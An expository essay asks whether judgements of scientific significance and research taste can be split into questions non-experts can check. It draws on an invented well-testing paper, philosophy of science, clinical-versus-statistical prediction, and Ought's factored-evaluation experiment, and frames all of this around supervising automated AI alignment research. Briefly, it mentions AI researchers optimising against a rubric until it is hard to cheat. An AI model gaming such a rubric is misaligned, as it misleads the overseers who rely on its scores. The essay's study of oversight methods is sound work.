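# Can scientific significance and research taste be broken into checkable questions?

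## What it means to break a judgement of research into parts

People who judge research want to know whether it is right and whether it matters. Journals and funding agencies ask peer reviewers, who are specialists in the same field, to answer both questions before a paper is published or a proposal is funded. The person who makes the decision is often not a specialist. An editor handles papers from many fields, and a foundation's staff may fund work that none of them could have done. One remedy is to split the question "is this good research?" into smaller questions that a non-expert can answer or pass to someone who can, and then combine the answers into a verdict. This works well for proofs, calculations, references and formatting. Many researchers believe it fails for importance, interest and promise, which they think require an expert to judge the work as a whole.

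### An invented paper and ten questions

Suppose a programme officer at a rural health foundation receives a manuscript called *Pooled Testing for Private Wells* (both are made up). *Pooled Testing* describes a way to find contaminated wells cheaply. Instead of testing every water sample separately, researchers mix samples from 32 wells and test the mixture. If it is clean, one test has cleared all 32 wells. If it is not, they split the group in half, test one half, and keep halving until they find a contaminated well. This takes five more tests, because halving 32 five times leaves one. They then set that well aside, test a mixture of the remaining ones, and start again if the result is positive.

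The manuscript contains a theorem. If there are *n* wells (a multiple of 32) and at most *d* of them are contaminated, the scheme finds every contaminated well with at most

*n*/32 + 6*d*

tests: one for each group of 32, and for each contaminated well five for the halving and one for the retest. With 1,024 wells and at most ten contaminated, that makes 32 + 60 = 92 tests instead of 1,024. The authors also report a field trial in one county, with a table of results and forty references, and they predict at the end that others will extend the method to soil and air.

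Here are ten questions that the officer might want answered. A "trained outsider" is someone with a scientific education in another field.

| | Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the forty cited works exist? | Anyone |
| 2 | Do the numbers in the text match the table? | Anyone |
| 3 | Do the cited works support the sentences that cite them? | A trained outsider with a good library |
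| 4 | Does the proof hold? | A trained outsider, perhaps with proof-checking software |
| 5 | Does the authors' code, run on their data, reproduce the table? | A trained outsider with a computer |
| 6 | Did the authors pick the trial wells fairly? | A trained outsider, preferably a statistician |
| 7 | Can a laboratory still detect one bad sample after 31 clean ones have diluted it? | A specialist in water chemistry |
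| 8 | Is the result new? | A specialist in pooled testing |
| 9 | Does anyone need it? | A specialist in rural water supply |
| 10 | Will it open further work? | A specialist, if anyone |

Some papers fail even the questions that anyone can answer. A 2026 article in The Next Web about new penalties at arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, reported a study of invented references. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. arXiv suspends authors on evidence of this sort, which a reader can recognise without knowing the field. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". This includes citations of papers that do not exist and comments that a language model has left in the text, such as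 an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

With the right tool, an outsider can answer some questions that would otherwise need a specialist. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a competition math problem, where checking an answer is trivial for anyone who has the answer key. Similarly, reading code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases quickly shows whether it works. Some tools help only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to check whether someone is a Dutch footballer, but a name missing from the list still has to be checked another way. A search engine helps only partly with Question 8, because it finds earlier work that uses the same name for an idea but may well miss the same idea under another name.

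### Validity, significance and taste

Questions 1 to 7 are about *validity* (also called correctness or soundness), which means whether the research's proofs, data, methods and inferences hold up. The last three are about *significance*, or how much a result matters if it is right. Validity questions can be hard too. The officer could not answer question 7 alone, for example. Question 8 fits less neatly, since novelty is a fact about the existing literature. It belongs with significance because a result that someone else published long ago usually adds less.

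Significance has several components, and a result can have one without the others. *Importance* is how much depends on the result, in practice or elsewhere in science. *Interest* is how far it surprises or enlightens people who know the subject. *Fruitfulness* is how much later work it makes possible. A trial showing that a cheap generic drug does as well as an expensive one is important if it saves a health service millions, even if pharmacologists learn nothing unexpected from it. Every even perfect number (a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6 or 28) ends in 6 or 8, which is interesting, though almost nothing depends on it. A catalogue of star positions may be uninteresting and settle no question, yet astronomers can build on it for generations. An important result can also lead to no further work, if it answers the last question anyone had about its subject.

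*Research taste* is a researcher's ability to tell, before the outcome is known, which questions, ideas and methods are worth pursuing, whereas significance is a property of a result. The wells paper relied on taste in the decision to work on pooling rather than, say, a cheaper test strip, and in each choice between two possible experiments. A researcher may discover within hours that an experiment was badly designed, but it can take years to discover that a problem was badly chosen, and by then much else has changed. This makes taste slow to learn and hard to measure.

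The officer is an *overseer*, someone who must accept, reject or reward the work but may lack the expertise to produce or fully understand it.

### Three tests for a decomposition

*Decomposition* means replacing one hard judgement with several smaller questions and combining the answers into one verdict. This requires a *combination rule*, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose the wells paper scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 out of five on four parts. Its average is 4. If the total is capped at one point above the weakest part, it gets a 2. If a paper fails whenever any part fails, the officer rejects it.

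A *holistic judgement* is a verdict on the whole work that is not calculated from scores for its parts. The same form can include both this verdict and scores for the parts. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), researchers graded proposals for AI safety projects. They gave one score for the problem, research question and deliverable, another for the approach, and a separate overall score for the full proposal, which was not calculated from the other two.

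A decomposition succeeds if the overseer can answer the parts reliably (*answerability*), the parts together cover what matters (*coverage*), and combining the answers doesn't require an expert (*combination*). It can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third, as the wells paper shows.

Suppose the officer asks four questions: is the paper right, is it new, does anyone need it, and will it open further work? The officer accepts the paper only if all four answers are yes. Coverage is fine because the list omits little of consequence, and combination is fine because a clerk could apply the rule. Answerability fails because the officer can't reliably tell whether a result is new. The officer searches for earlier work on pooled testing of wells, finds none, and records the result as new. But laboratories that screen blood have long pooled samples in much the same way, and a specialist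 would have thought of them at once.

When no answer key exists, researchers often check whether answers are reliable by measuring *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often, or how closely, independent judges give the same verdict on the same work. If judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, but they can also agree because they share a mistake. If there is a reference label, researchers can also measure *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the judge's choice of the better item matches the label, which would be 50% for guessing.

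Suppose the officer now keeps only questions 1 to 6, hires a statistician to answer them, and rejects the paper if any answer is no. The statistician answers all six correctly, and every answer is yes, so the paper passes. But no question covers whether a county could use the method. The law requires a separate certificate for every well, so a clean result for a mixture is useless to the people it was meant for. This is a failure of coverage. An overseer who notices such a gap may try to fill it with a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the quality one cares about, such as the number of later papers that cite this one. The proxy fills the gap only to the extent that it tracks that quality.

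The combination test is the easiest to overlook. Trustworthy specialists might answer all ten questions for the officer and report that the proof holds, that dilution hides the contamination in one bad group out of twenty, that the scheme is old in blood screening but new for wells, that poor counties which now test nothing would adopt it, and that further work will probably be modest. Even if every answer is right and nothing is missing, whether the foundation should fund the next stage depends on how one weighs the contaminated wells it misses against counties with no testing at all, and on whether an old idea in a new place counts as new. A strict rule and an average give opposite verdicts, and the officer would need to know the subject to choose between them.

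Answers can also depend on one another. The saving in tests and the demand from poor counties both depend on the assumption that contamination is rare. By the method's formula, once more than 165 of the 1,024 wells are contaminated, the guaranteed maximum number of tests exceeds 1,024, and a county would do better to test every well. An officer who counts "large saving" and "strong demand" as two separate points in favour is counting the same assumption twice. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats this as a general obstacle to recombining the parts of a judgement. Ten studies that support the same conclusion are much weaker evidence than they look if they share an assumption that may be false, and the reader may not know that they share it.

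### Why the question has become pressing

Editors and funders used forms and checklists long before language models existed, but AI systems now help to produce, or produce by themselves, more research than experts can read. arXiv receives about 24,000 submissions a month on average, according to Physics Today. In the autumn of 2026 it decided to cap the number that one person may submit, which sharpened a debate about low-quality work made with AI (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*). TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* (2026) cites an analysis in *Science* of more than two million preprints, which found that output rose by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on the field, among authors who seem to use AI. Some of that growth is welcome, because scientists who are not native speakers of English can now present their work better. But the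 number of expert readers has not grown to match. Charlotte Beaudart, a biomedical researcher at the University of Namur, gets up to about twenty invitations to review in a day and declines as many as 90% of them.

Those figures mostly cover people who write with AI's help, but AI agents can also do the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude to work on an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Scores run from 0, no better than the weak teacher, to 1, as good as a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about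 $18,000.

The agents could work with so little supervision because a computer scored every attempt. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) calls this kind of work "number-go-up" research, which is judged mainly by whether a clear quantitative measure improved. Wen and colleagues themselves note that most alignment research has no such measure. Even where there is one, it leaves part of the judgement open. When they tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The benchmarks developers use to measure AI also favour work that a computer can score. *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that they include few tasks that need a human grader, so the results probably overstate what models can do.

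Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and one of Wen's co-authors, has long hoped to supervise such work by checking it, because evaluating work should be easier than producing it, and easier still with an AI assistant to point out flaws. But in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike wrote that many of the tasks in question "might not have one crisp, correct answer". Judging whether a piece of alignment research is any good is one of these tasks. In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reported little progress on the harder tasks of this sort and named research taste as a possible bottleneck. For some areas, Leike suggested writing a careful rubric, letting the automated researchers optimise against it, and refining it until it is hard to cheat. The three tests apply to such a rubric because it breaks a judgement into parts.

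The vocabulary of *crisp* and *fuzzy* tasks also comes from Leike, in an essay from November 2024. As Bowkis and colleagues use the terms, a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so one can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ about what counts as a good result. The two are ends of a spectrum, and a task's place on it does not determine who can judge it. Question 4 on the officer's list, about the proof, is crisp, though most people could not answer it unaided. A child can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, but the task is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus.

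Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower class, the *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, for which human judgement is systematically flawed. Specialists' judgement can be flawed too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. So "specialist" in the officer's table means the best available judge, who may still be wrong.

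"Hard to verify" also covers several kinds of task. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, another LessWrong essay, compares the usual division into easy and hard to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. In a comment published with the essay, a reader singles out tasks that are merely expensive to check, and expects AI to take those over much sooner than the rest. The wells paper raises both sorts of question. Repeating the field trial in five more counties would be expensive, but the results would be plain enough. No amount of money could show this year whether the paper will lead to further work.

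Decomposition can be useful even if some fuzzy questions remain. According to Bowkis and colleagues, it helps as long as people can judge each part correctly more easily than they can judge the whole. They write that it is an open question whether the hard judgements in alignment research meet even this condition.

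## The argument that significance needs judgement of the whole, and the replies

The usual argument for leaving significance to experts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can name everything that makes research significant, so every list of questions leaves something out.
2. Only an expert can score the qualities that people can name.
3. Even with all the scores in hand, no rule turns them into the right verdict.
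4. So an expert has to judge the work as a whole.

The three premises, if true, make a decomposition fail the tests of coverage, answerability and combination respectively, and they support different conclusions. If only experts can score the parts, an overseer needs experts but could hire a different one for each question, and none of them would have to judge the whole paper. The conclusion that someone must judge the work as a whole depends on one of the other two premises, that part of its merit has no name or that no rule can combine the scores.

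### Can anyone name the parts?

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, is the classic source for the view that nobody can break significance into checkable questions. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with people who can ride a bicycle or swim but usually can't explain how they keep their balance or stay afloat. Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on the parts of a thing while attending to the whole, and that a part loses its meaning when we turn our full attention to it. A reader who studies the shape of each letter stops following the sentence. A referee who works through a paper criterion by criterion might lose sight of its importance in the same way.

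Yet Polanyi (1962) also listed criteria for scientific merit in *The Republic of Science*. A contribution must first be *plausible*, given what scientists currently believe. Its *scientific value* depends on its accuracy, its systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of its subject. Its *originality* depends on how much it would surprise other scientists. In his view, physics studies less interesting things than biology does, but makes up for it in accuracy and theoretical scope. He considered the discovery of Neptune daring and ingenious but of no great systematic importance. Plausibility and accuracy are mostly matters of validity, and the other criteria are matters of significance.

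Polanyi thought that one could name the main components of merit, but he argued that the methods of scientific inquiry "cannot be explicitly formulated" and pass from master to apprentice as an art does. He took this as support for his view that scientists also learn from a tradition how to appreciate merit.

Someone else may be able to describe a skill that its owner can't explain. Cyclists don't know how they balance, but engineers have written equations for it. Similarly, a list of criteria might reproduce an expert's verdicts even if the expert never consults it. One could test this by collecting an expert's verdicts on many papers, scoring the same papers against the list, and measuring how well the scores predict the verdicts. The predictions probably wouldn't be perfect, but Polanyi's argument gives no reason to think they would be far off.

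One of Polanyi's own examples bears on scoring. In June 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published some simple experiments in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*. They seemed to show that hydrogen atoms hitting a metal wire could transfer up to a hundred electron volts of energy to it. If true, Polanyi wrote, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating, and they appear to have missed nothing. The question they were answering can be named, since it was whether the result was plausible, but they couldn't give reasons that an outsider could check. An overseer who relied on the author's reputation, the journal and the absence of any visible error would have misjudged the result.

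### Can a non-expert score them?

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1977) named five standard criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A theory is fruitful if it discloses new phenomena, or new relationships among known ones. Kuhn was writing about the choice between rival theories, but referees face the same difficulties on a smaller scale when they judge whether a paper should be published.

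One difficulty is that each criterion is imprecise. Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Earth stands still at the centre, and Copernicus's, in which it moves around the Sun. Which is simpler depends on the task. Predicting a planet's position took about the same amount of calculation with either. But to explain the broad features of planetary motion, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, Copernicus needed only one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two.

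Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that splitting the criterion can remove this kind of ambiguity. Simplicity becomes two unambiguous criteria, ease of calculation and economy of mathematics. Supporters of decomposition hope for this, since an outsider with some training can count circles. But someone must now decide how much each kind of simplicity matters. Okasha considers this weighting problem more fundamental than the ambiguity, and every further split makes it worse.

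Accuracy can also be split into parts. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had hardly addressed. But only the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. A chemist could score each theory separately on weights and on resemblances, but would then have to decide which mattered more.

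Fruitfulness is harder to split into questions that anyone can answer now, because it depends on future discoveries. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kuhn adds that if nobody had found other reasons to prefer Copernicus's system, its accuracy would never have been improved and his work might have been forgotten.

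Experts can't always predict practical importance either. In January 1945 Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein published it. Within months the first atomic bomb had exploded. Polanyi told the story to show that nobody can steer science towards practical benefits, but it is also a reason to doubt experts' scores for practical importance, so the premise that only experts can score the parts may overstate their ability.

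### Can a rule combine the scores?

The other difficulty Kuhn raises is that the criteria conflict. Two scientists can agree on the criteria, and on how well each theory meets them, and still choose different theories because they weight the criteria differently. Kuhn thought that both could be rational. As Okasha explains, Kuhn's famous denial that there is an algorithm for choosing theories means that there are many acceptable algorithms and no neutral way to choose among them.

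Suppose that experts score two papers out of ten for three components of significance. The scores are invented.

| | Importance | Interest | Fruitfulness | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 162 |
| Paper B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 216 |

Paper A has the higher average because its three-point leads on importance and interest together outweigh Paper B's four-point lead on fruitfulness. Paper B has the higher product because multiplication depends on the ratios between scores rather than the differences. A's scores for importance and interest are each 1.5 times B's, which together give it an advantage of 2.25 times, but B's score for fruitfulness is three times A's.

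Sometimes the meaning of the scores determines how to combine them. If one score is the chance that a project will succeed and the other is the benefit if it does, multiplying them gives the expected benefit. Okasha gives the example of Bayesian reasoning, which ranks theories by multiplying each theory's probability before the evidence came in by the probability of the evidence if the theory were true. Bayesians have sophisticated arguments for multiplying here, but nobody has a comparable argument for how to combine scores for importance, interest and fruitfulness.

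It is not even clear that adding or multiplying these scores is meaningful. Okasha thinks one could perhaps rank theories by fruitfulness, but that it hardly makes sense to say the gap between two theories is bigger than the gap between two others. If so, the scores in the table only record an order, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Changing the numbers this way can reverse the result without changing which paper is better on any component. If every 6 becomes an 8, B wins on the average too, by 8 to 6.7. If every 2 becomes a 5 instead, A wins on the product, by 405 to 216.

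One might therefore use only the rankings, but this leads to a worse problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem in 1951 about combining voters' rankings into one ranking for society, and Okasha applies it by treating each criterion as a voter. A reasonable rule should:

- work whatever the rankings are,
- prefer a theory that is better on every criterion,
- order any two theories by looking only at how the criteria rank those two, and
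- not let one criterion always get its way.

With three or more theories, no rule can do all of this. Where Kuhn saw too many acceptable rules, Arrow's theorem leaves none.

Scientists can avoid this problem by using more information than rankings contain. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that they grade each theory on each criterion, using one common scale with grades such as Good or Fair. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* makes a similar proposal. With grades, infinitely many rules satisfy conditions much like Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem objects to turning the grades into points and averaging them, because the number of points per grade is arbitrary and a single mistaken grade always affects the result. He prefers a rule called Majority Judgment, which gives each theory its median grade. If two theories tie, scientists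 compare the grades on either side of the median and choose the theory whose grades are higher or closer together.

Boyer-Kassem applies this rule to an imaginary astronomer from around 1600. The astronomer grades Ptolemy's theory Good for accuracy, Good for consistency with the physics of the time, and Fair for simplicity. Copernicus's theory gets Good, Bad and Very Good on the same criteria. Both have a middle grade of Good, and Ptolemy's wins the tie because its other grades are closer together. But if the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus's wins. The rule is principled and easy to apply mechanically, but someone still has to choose the weights.

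Scientists may have less freedom in weighting the criteria than Kuhn suggests. John Norton, in his notes for the University of Pittsburgh course *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011*, objects that Kuhn calls the criteria "values", as if scientists simply chose them. Whether a criterion helps scientists find true theories is a question of fact. Consistency helps, for example, because an inconsistent theory can't be true. Norton finds simplicity much harder to justify, since the world isn't simple. If criteria matter because of their results, one could learn how much weight each deserves by looking at those results.

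An overseer with too many acceptable rules is also better off than one with none, and could pick any of them. Expert judgement of the whole is necessary only if experts do better by combining the considerations in their heads than a fixed rule does. Showing that reasonable people would choose different rules isn't enough. Psychologists have been comparing expert judgement with fixed rules since the middle of the twentieth century, though on other subjects.

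### Formulas against overall impressions

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would reoffend. In *clinical* prediction, an expert forms an overall impression from all the information. In *statistical* or *mechanical* prediction, a fixed formula combines the information. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

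In 1979 Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, argued that even crude formulas tend to beat experts, which could help an overseer who doesn't know the best weights. One such formula puts all the predictors on the same scale and adds them up with equal weights. This works because good candidates tend to be good in several respects, so most sensible weightings put them in nearly the same order. The weights matter more for lopsided cases like Paper A. If most papers are more like Paper B, an overseer can worry less about Kuhn's problem.

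Later research supports Meehl. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is a meta-analysis of studies predicting outcomes that included supervisors' ratings, promotion, performance in training and students' grades. Predictions were consistently and substantially worse when people combined the data holistically than when a formula did, even if those people were experts who knew the jobs and organisations. For job performance, using a formula improved prediction by more than 50%, according to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News. For example, a 50% improvement would raise the correlation between predicted and later performance from 0.30 to 0.45.

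A likely reason is that people are bad at weighing many factors together. Yarkoni, in *what Paul Meehl might say about graduate school admissions*, compares the task to buying a car. A buyer may know that satisfaction will depend on factors such as horsepower, handling, mileage and comfort, and still be unable to work out how much each should count. A formula also gives the same answer whenever it is applied to the same file, whereas an expert may not.

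This is good evidence against the premise that no rule can combine the scores as well as an expert. It is a problem for any funder that collects scores for the parts but leaves the overall score to reviewers' judgement, as the US National Institutes of Health does.

But experts often supply the scores that the formula combines. The Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborn babies, adds up marks of 0, 1 or 2 for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. Adding the marks is easy, but judging a baby's muscle tone takes training. Dawes thought that experts are good at choosing what to look at and scoring it, but weak at combining the scores. So the statistical evidence doesn't refute the premise about scoring. A foundation could replace its panel's discussion with a formula and still need the panel to supply the scores.

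Researchers also need a measured outcome to test the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, begin with parole in Pennsylvania, where a board considers many offenders for release once they have served half of their maximum sentence. A few years later, police and court records show who got into trouble again. Employers can similarly use performance ratings, and universities can use grades. There is no such record of how significant a paper turned out to be, and a proxy such as its citation count may measure something else. Without a measured outcome, researchers can't show whether a formula for significance is more accurate than an expert's impression.

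### Sharing out expert judgement, and learning it

Even if the scores have to come from experts, an overseer may not need someone who understands everything. Polanyi explains in *The Republic of Science* why science manages without such a person. Each scientist understands only a tiny fraction of science but can usually judge some of the neighbouring fields as well, and these areas overlap. An astronomer and a doctor may have no basis for comparing each other's work, but a chain of scientists connects them, and each scientist in the chain can check that their neighbours apply similar standards. Polanyi thought that this keeps standards of merit uniform "all the way from astronomy to medicine". He suggested in a footnote that governments could compare the claims of thousands of departments in the same way.

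The officer with the manuscript on pooled testing could use a short chain of this kind. A rural water engineer can say whether counties need the method, and knows enough chemistry to choose a chemist to ask about dilution. This divides the work among judges instead of among criteria, so each judge can still judge holistically. But most people in the network endorse most opinions at second hand, so mistakes spread along the chain as easily as sound judgements do. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong and may suppress original work for a time. He thought this was acceptable in order to keep out cranks. Neighbouring fields might also all overrate the same kind of work, and their agreement would then look like a uniform standard.

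Polanyi's apprentices learn their standards from a master. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and has mentored many new researchers, describes this learning more mechanically. Nanda thinks that talent helps but that research taste is mostly learned, much as a neural network learns, by starting out bad and improving with data.

Because feedback on big decisions is slow, Nanda advises researchers to make many small predictions. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, they should guess the answer and the reasons, and if they guess wrong, find out what they missed. They can also guess a paper's methods and results before reading them, and write down why an idea seems promising before trying it. Nanda warns that researchers usually become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are good.

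If Nanda is right, an expert's taste is less mysterious than it seems, and an overseer who can't judge a research idea can also use that taste by checking how often the expert's past predictions came true. But the fastest feedback comes from a mentor's opinion, and a student who learns to predict that opinion acquires the mentor's taste, including the mentor's mistakes. Predicting an experiment's result avoids this problem, though it reveals less about whether the experiment was worth doing.

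### One part that nobody can split

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that breaking problems down works well enough in general. Wentworth is criticising proposals for supervising AI in which a person or model splits a hard problem into smaller ones and passes these to assistants, who may split them again. Wentworth accepts that some things divide well, such as the work on a production line, and is more hopeful about mathematics than about real-world problems. But because these proposals rely on splitting at every level, they need almost every problem to be splittable, and a single part that nobody can split may ruin the result.

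Wentworth's evidence comes mostly from ordinary business. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would get a much better contract than the two of them working together. Wentworth has seen the same thing with product designers who can write code. Companies have long had a strong incentive to solve this problem, but they still have no general solution.

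These examples are informal, but Polanyi described a similar problem in research. If helpers divide the pieces of a large jigsaw puzzle equally and each works alone, few of the pieces in any one pile will fit together. They do much better if they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that everyone can respond to each new piece. Answers to questions about significance often depend on each other in the same way, so a chemist's finding about dilution may change what the water engineer should say about demand.

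Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, replied that the failures of human institutions may not carry over. People in a company want different things, and each has a reason to claim credit and hide mistakes. Economists' explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend heavily on such conflicts of interest. Copies of one AI model might all have the same goal, and there could be as many of them as the work required. Dai was also sceptical of the proposals, but thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would still not be enough. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about twenty people, where nearly everyone was trying to help, still had plenty of coordination problems. On this view, much of the difficulty is finding out what other people know and need.

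The objection is less damaging for an overseer who only wants to judge research. If nobody can split the question of whether a paper will open further work, the overseer can give that whole question to a specialist and break down the rest. This doesn't work if no human specialist is good enough to judge the work, which is the situation the AI proposals are meant for. Dai's reply would then matter a great deal, but it mainly concerns motives and the supply of labour, and the officer in the wells example could not combine the specialists' answers even though they were honest.

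## Judging arguments one step at a time: Ought's 2020 experiment

Wentworth and Dai relied mostly on the experience of companies when they argued about splitting problems. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea on people. In *factored evaluation*, someone who can't judge a piece of work divides the judging into small steps and gives each one to a person who sees almost nothing else. If this worked, an overseer could check an expert's argument without finding anyone who understands all of it.

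Ought divided up the judging of work rather than its production, since checking is often easier. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an early version in which a judge had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which another judge chose between two answers. In one of these trees of questions, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. The next experiment used small trees that experts built in advance.

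### How the experiment worked

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, 2020) used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, true or false, by dividing it into sub-claims and supporting each with quotations from the review. A second expert completed this *claim tree* by attacking each step with other quotations, for example to show that the first expert had quoted something out of context.

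Trees came in three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added sub-claims between the claim and the quotations, so some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true, and others estimated how likely one sub-claim was given its quotations. Each answer was a *credence*, a probability from 0% to 100%. At least four judges evaluated each step, and none of them saw the review.

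Ought combined their answers with a *weakest-link rule*, which rejects the whole tree if any step fails. Whether a step fails depends on a chosen percentile and threshold. With the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, a step passes if, when its credences are ranked from lowest to highest, the one a quarter of the way up is above 50%.

One tree was an argument for the false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The tree had four sub-claims and therefore five steps. The credences below are invented to show how the rule works.

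| Step | Four judges' credences (%) | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sub-claims support the main claim | 20, 70, 84, 90 | 21.5 | 57.5 | 77 |
| The reviewer stresses the film's politics | 60, 80, 85, 95 | 60.6 | 75 | 82.5 |
| The reviewer stresses its criticism of communism | 55, 75, 80, 90 | 55.6 | 70 | 77.5 |
| The reviewer describes its politically charged reception | 65, 85, 90, 95 | 65.6 | 80 | 87.5 |
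| The reviewer is excited that it is spreading despite the ban | 50, 90, 95, 100 | 51.2 | 80 | 92.5 |

The first step has the lowest score in every column, so the verdict depends on that score. At the 25th percentile the step scores 57.5, so the false claim passes with a threshold of 50. The claim also passes at the 50th percentile with a threshold of 75. At the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29, it fails because one of the four judges gave the first step 20%, so this setting nearly gives every judge a veto.

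### Results that depend on the settings

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. When shown no evidence, judges gave both true and false claims a median credence of 50%, so they weren't relying on what they already believed about the films.

In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, *recall* is the share of true claims that the rule accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were right. Ought cared most about precision because it wanted to avoid accepting false claims. For the "best fit" row at each depth, it looked for the settings with the highest recall among those with precision above 80%.

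| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, best fit | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1, best fit | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2, best fit | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought chose the best-fit settings after seeing the data, which makes the results look better than they are. In the first row, for example, the judges had no evidence, yet precision is perfect because the rule accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. Other reasonable settings at depth 2 lower accuracy to 0.59 or 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

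The evidence that depth helps is even weaker. At depth 2, the best-fit rule accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1. Some depth-2 judges could read more text than any depth-1 judge, and Ought's employees had chosen claims that suited depth-2 trees. Ought concluded that the results didn't show a significant difference between the two depths.

The settings matter so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps the average credence was above 50% even when the claim was false. Averaging would have accepted many false claims, so the best-fit rule relies on the most sceptical judge. On the three tests, a clerk could apply the rule, but someone has to choose its settings, and the judges didn't answer the parts reliably.

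Showing judges the whole argument doesn't guarantee better answers. In *debate*, a related proposal for supervising AI, two sides argue and the judge usually reads the entire exchange. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about mystery stories, and their accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another.

### What the judges missed

Using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, Ought analyzed nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed. Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes that more careful experts could avoid, such as making a vague claim or choosing a quotation badly. Three other kinds of error are more likely to recur when people judge the significance of research.

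The most common mistake was overlooking missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed. In the example about China, the sub-claims mention the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but none of them connects the two. The reviewer was pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no quotation from the review could show what the argument lacked.

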